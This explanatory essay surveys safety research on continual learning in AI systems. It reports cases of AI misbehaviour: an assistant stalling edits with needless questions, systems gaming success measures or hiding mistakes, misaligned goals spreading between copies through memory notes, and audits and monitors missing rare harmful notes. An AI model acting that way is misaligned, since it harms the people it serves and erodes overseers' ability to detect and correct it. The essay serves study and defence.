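People can read a learning mechanism that people wrote, but they can't tell from reading it what the system will learn. Cursor's engineers chose the rewards that trained Composer, and Composer still learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Oxford AIGI describes a subtler case, in which an imaginary coding assistant updates its weights to satisfy users. Suppose that of every 100 users who object when it refuses a request, 95 have a good reason, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant gets more approval if it gives way whenever someone objects, so over thousands of conversations it also becomes more willing to help the five who have no good reason. An engineer reading the update rule could foresee this only by guessing what users would say.

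Byrnes expects people to design the learning mechanism but doesn't think this would make it safe. According to *Perspectives on continual learning* (2026), Byrnes argues that people can't reliably hold even their own future selves to their present intentions, and that an AI system that keeps learning couldn't either.

When gradient descent finds the mechanism, there may be no rule that a person can read. Luo could find out what Disco103's memory did only by experimenting on it. But if the developer trained the assistant on simulated six-month jobs, its behaviour in month six has affected its score many times. The developer could also test in those runs whether the assistant behaves well, for example whether it still refuses to backdate an invoice after half a year, and train against failures. Without such tests, a high score shows only that the assistant kept doing well by the chosen measure,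 and hiding mistakes might have raised that score. Truncation weakens the evidence further, because harm that appears months later falls outside the window.

Transfer leaves developers with the least evidence. The mechanism is just as hard to read, and if the assistant trained only on week-long jobs, by month six it has been running 26 times as long as any job it trained on. The AI laboratories are currently relying on transfer, so this may well be the usual case. Developers can still run long tests after training, which would take far fewer runs than long training. These tests could reveal bad behaviour in month six, but training would have had no chance to correct it.

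### Bounded and readable updates

People may be able to read what a learning mechanism stores, such as an assistant's notes, even if nobody can explain how gradient descent taught the assistant to take them. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a forum series from Aether, a small AI safety research organisation, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2026) therefore classify learning systems by the updates they make. Bounded updates keep a system fairly close to the version the developer tested, while unbounded ones can take it arbitrarily far away. Readable updates let people see what has changed. Arike and colleagues treat both properties as matters of degree, and think the risks are much more severe when updates are unbounded and unreadable. Sharing unreadable memories among many copies of a system would add to the danger.

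Limiting what a system learns in use is separate from being able to read it. A developer could strictly limit the size of a LoRA's weights without knowing what they mean, and a plain-text memory, though readable, could grow until it affected everything the assistant did.

Text is also easier to correct than weights. If a stored document contains something harmful, the developer can delete it, but Oxford AIGI points out that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The developer could restore an older copy of the weights, but the system would lose everything useful it had learned since.

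### How learning could change a system's values

Arike and colleagues describe three ways a system's goals and values could change after release. In the simplest, the job becomes the training data. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the system learns from whatever its employer rewards. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and a system might do the same. The change could also spread beyond the job, because training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

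A system could also change its values by thinking about them. The researcher Richard Ngo describes value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. A person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian this way, concluding that welfare was what mattered all along. Arike and colleagues expect AI systems to reflect on their values when, among other things, their goals conflict, human preferences are unclear, or developers ask them to. A system that learns can keep its conclusions after the session ends and build on them.

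A new belief can change how a system behaves without changing its goal. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to help people and avoid harming them. If it concludes that some AI systems count as people, it will treat those systems very differently. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning. He also thinks reflection could make an agent's values stable and coherent, which might turn out well or badly.

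Researchers disagree about how much reflection would change an agent's values. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a survey in which eight of nine respondents expected continually learning language-model agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative agents to drift significantly as a result. The sample is very small. The two answers are compatible, since an agent could examine its values and keep them. The case that reflection would cause lasting changes still rests mostly on argument and on comparisons with people.

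The third way is for values to spread between copies of a system through shared notes or weight updates. A copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on, unlike one that only wants to finish today's invoices, so such goals could spread more than others even if they are rare at first. Arike and colleagues add that the three processes could combine, with one copy picking up a bad goal while working, generalising it through reflection and passing it on.

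### What an audit before release cannot reproduce

Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Redwood Research, 2025) explains why tests before release might miss such a change. A model might almost always behave well but occasionally write a note that nudges later copies toward a misaligned goal, meaning one its developers would not endorse. Some of those copies might then strengthen the note, until the goal affects most of what the system does.

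An audit could miss the first note because it is rare. If it appears once in a million sessions, an audit of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of including it. If customers run 100 million sessions, it will appear about 100 times, and because memory persists, even one of those notes might affect later sessions.

A larger audit would not fully solve the problem. Auditors could give the model an artificial memory as large as the one it will have after six months, but the real memory will be shaped by the assistant's own earlier actions. A note from January affects what the assistant does in February, which affects what it sees and decides to keep in March. The notes that remain in June have survived many such choices, and Mallen argues that auditors may be unable to simulate a causal chain that long.

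The origin of the learning mechanism also affects what a developer can give auditors. Training on simulated six-month jobs produces thousands of memories with six-month histories within the simulation, which a developer who relies on transfer from week-long jobs does not have.

In 2025 Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". Nobody had seen a clear example, and he did not know whether the values would spread through a memory bank, shared documents or updates to the weights.

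### Experiments since then

Later experiments have tested parts of this argument. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave several language models a memory of past successes and failures in simulated jobs, without changing their weights. The models never behaved unsafely in the test without the memory, but with it they sometimes exploited the measure of success at the expense of the people they were supposed to serve. Memory alone can therefore change a model's behavior, even when it contains only ordinary records of work.

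In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas spread between agents. They put six agents on a shared coding project and gave one an idea to promote, using wording that an automated search had optimised for spreading. In one run, agents took up the cause of whale welfare and recorded it in their memory files. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

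Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested a setup closer to Mallen's scenario. They gave an agent a bad goal that it could not act on in its current session. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, inherited the first agent's memory. When the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, the second agent carried it out in 58% of runs. When the instructions described only what the first agent cared about, the second agent did so in 18%. In control runs where the first agent had normal instructions, the bad action never occurred.

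Das and colleagues also placed up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In eight of the ten cases, the memory grew considerably, and in five of those eight the goal remained almost as effective after 100 sessions as at the start. It faded in the three cases with the most harmful goals. In one of these, a later agent recognised the note as malicious and wrote a warning beside it. The later agents could add notes but not delete them, so a system that tidies its memory might lose such goals sooner, or might summarise them into something harder to recognise.

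These results make the transmission step much less speculative. They give little evidence of how often a bad goal would arise, because the researchers supplied the goal and searched for instructions that worked. Das and colleagues describe their claims as being about existence, not frequency.

Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent's misaligned goals persisted after it had summarised its own context several times. The summaries may have passed on false assumptions, which the agent then treated as settled in later contexts.

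Mallen's 2026 follow-up for Redwood Research, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls the spread of misalignment during use the most plausible way for AI systems to become consistently and adversarially misaligned in the near future. But he thought this quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company safety reports he reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed the risk explicitly.

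### Testing the path instead of the starting point

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators study how a system changes with experience. It represents the system's behaviour as p(y | z, x), the probability of output y given request x and internal state z, which includes the system's notes and weights. One round of tests can describe a frozen model because its z never changes, but a learning system's z changes after every interaction, and differently in each customer's copy.

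Evaluators would run many copies of the system through long series of sessions, using scripted requests, simulated users, and tasks the system chooses itself. At regular intervals, they would switch learning off and measure each copy's capabilities, such as how well it plans, and its propensities, such as how honest it is or what it refuses to do. They would use the changes in these measurements over time to estimate how often ordinary use leads to bad behaviour, how easily an attacker could cause it, and how far any ability could grow. They would also train a monitor to forecast a released copy's behaviour from its current state and the experience it is about to have.

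Switching learning off during tests also addresses Oxford AIGI's concern that a system tested continually might learn to pass tests instead of learning to be safe.

Computation would probably not be the main obstacle. At the rate Cotra estimates for a frontier model, 1,000 six-month runs would take about 3 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Realistic companies would be harder to supply than computation, as they are for training. Even if all 1,000 runs went well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 failures if a million companies used the assistant.

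Pacchiardi and colleagues also discuss two ways forecasts could fail. Learning might be chaotic, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. If an error doubles every week, a measurement accurate to one part in a thousand is useless after ten weeks, and making it a thousand times more accurate extends this by only ten weeks. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour. Every test run could then settle into a good pattern, while a rare series of events after release leads to a bad one. A single run can reveal a bad pattern, but testing cannot prove that there are no others, however many runs are done.

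One of their suggestions is to prefer contractive update rules, which shrink the difference between two states each time both receive the same experience. This makes long-run behavior easier to predict, but it also makes the assistant forget. If differences shrink by 2% a day, about 97% of the effect of something learned in January has gone by July. A useful system would have to keep some lessons for longer, so developers could apply the rule to only part of it. They could also limit how much a system learns between tests, or pause learning when forecasts become unreliable. These measures are all easier to build into a rule that people write than to check in one that gradient descent has found.

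Some evaluations already follow agents over time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) measures reliability over 50 to 200 sessions, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compares agents' safety before and after they gain experience from harmless tasks. *No Reset* (2026), from Meta, uses existing tasks and scoring but doesn't reset the agent between tasks. Some models were less accurate without resets, and agents carried unchecked assumptions from one task into the next. Training in persistent sessions narrowed the accuracy gap, including in other domains, which slightly favours training over longer spans.

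### Readable notes, resets and repeated audits

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, also from the Aether series, recommends that agents store what they learn in plain language, write to memory only through visible actions, and let people edit or delete any entry. Developers who build tools around readable notes would also have a commercial reason to keep the notes readable.

Readable notes still don't guarantee effective oversight. Six months of work may produce more text than anyone can check, and a harmful note can look like ordinary advice. When Das and colleagues had another model screen each note before storage, the bad goals still got through about half as often. Learning through text may also be too limited for the hardest work. If Byrnes is right that open-ended learning requires changes to the weights, developers who want it will have to give up much of this readability.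 Arike and colleagues think companies might then keep unbounded systems mostly for internal use, although competition from open models could push them to release them.

A developer can reset a system without understanding what it has learned. Mallen points out that a developer can almost always return a system to the state it had at release. He also suggests deleting memory periodically, or dividing it among separate groups of copies so that a bad idea in one group can't reach the rest. But an assistant that is reset every month never benefits from more than a month of learning.

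Repeated audits allow longer learning, but *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* argues that if developers correct only the drift they detect, undetectable drift accumulates. Suppose that each month 1% of copies drift in a way the audit catches and 0.1% in a way it misses. Even if developers fix the 1% every time, about 2.4% of copies would have an undetected problem after two years. Resetting every copy on a schedule, including those that pass the audit, would avoid this if the problem lies in what they have learned since release.

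Oxford AIGI proposes limiting how far a system may drift before it is evaluated again, and keeping logs of what it has learned. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour such as refusal are still intact, which could reveal damage before the behaviour changes. Researchers do not yet have mature tools for tracking those mechanisms as a model learns.

### How learning could help

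Learning in use could also make systems easier to align. A developer could correct a mistake soon after it appeared, without waiting for the next version. Readable memories would give people something to monitor besides the model's actions and written reasoning. Arike and colleagues add that an honest agent could explain its decisions better if it remembered its past work. One commenter on their essay suggested that what an agent chooses to remember may be a better sign of its values than what it says.

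It is unclear whether good values would be as easy to teach this way as new skills. But memory can carry corrections as well as bad goals, as the agent that left a warning for its successors showed. Developers should therefore look for such corrections before resetting a system, because the reset will erase them too.
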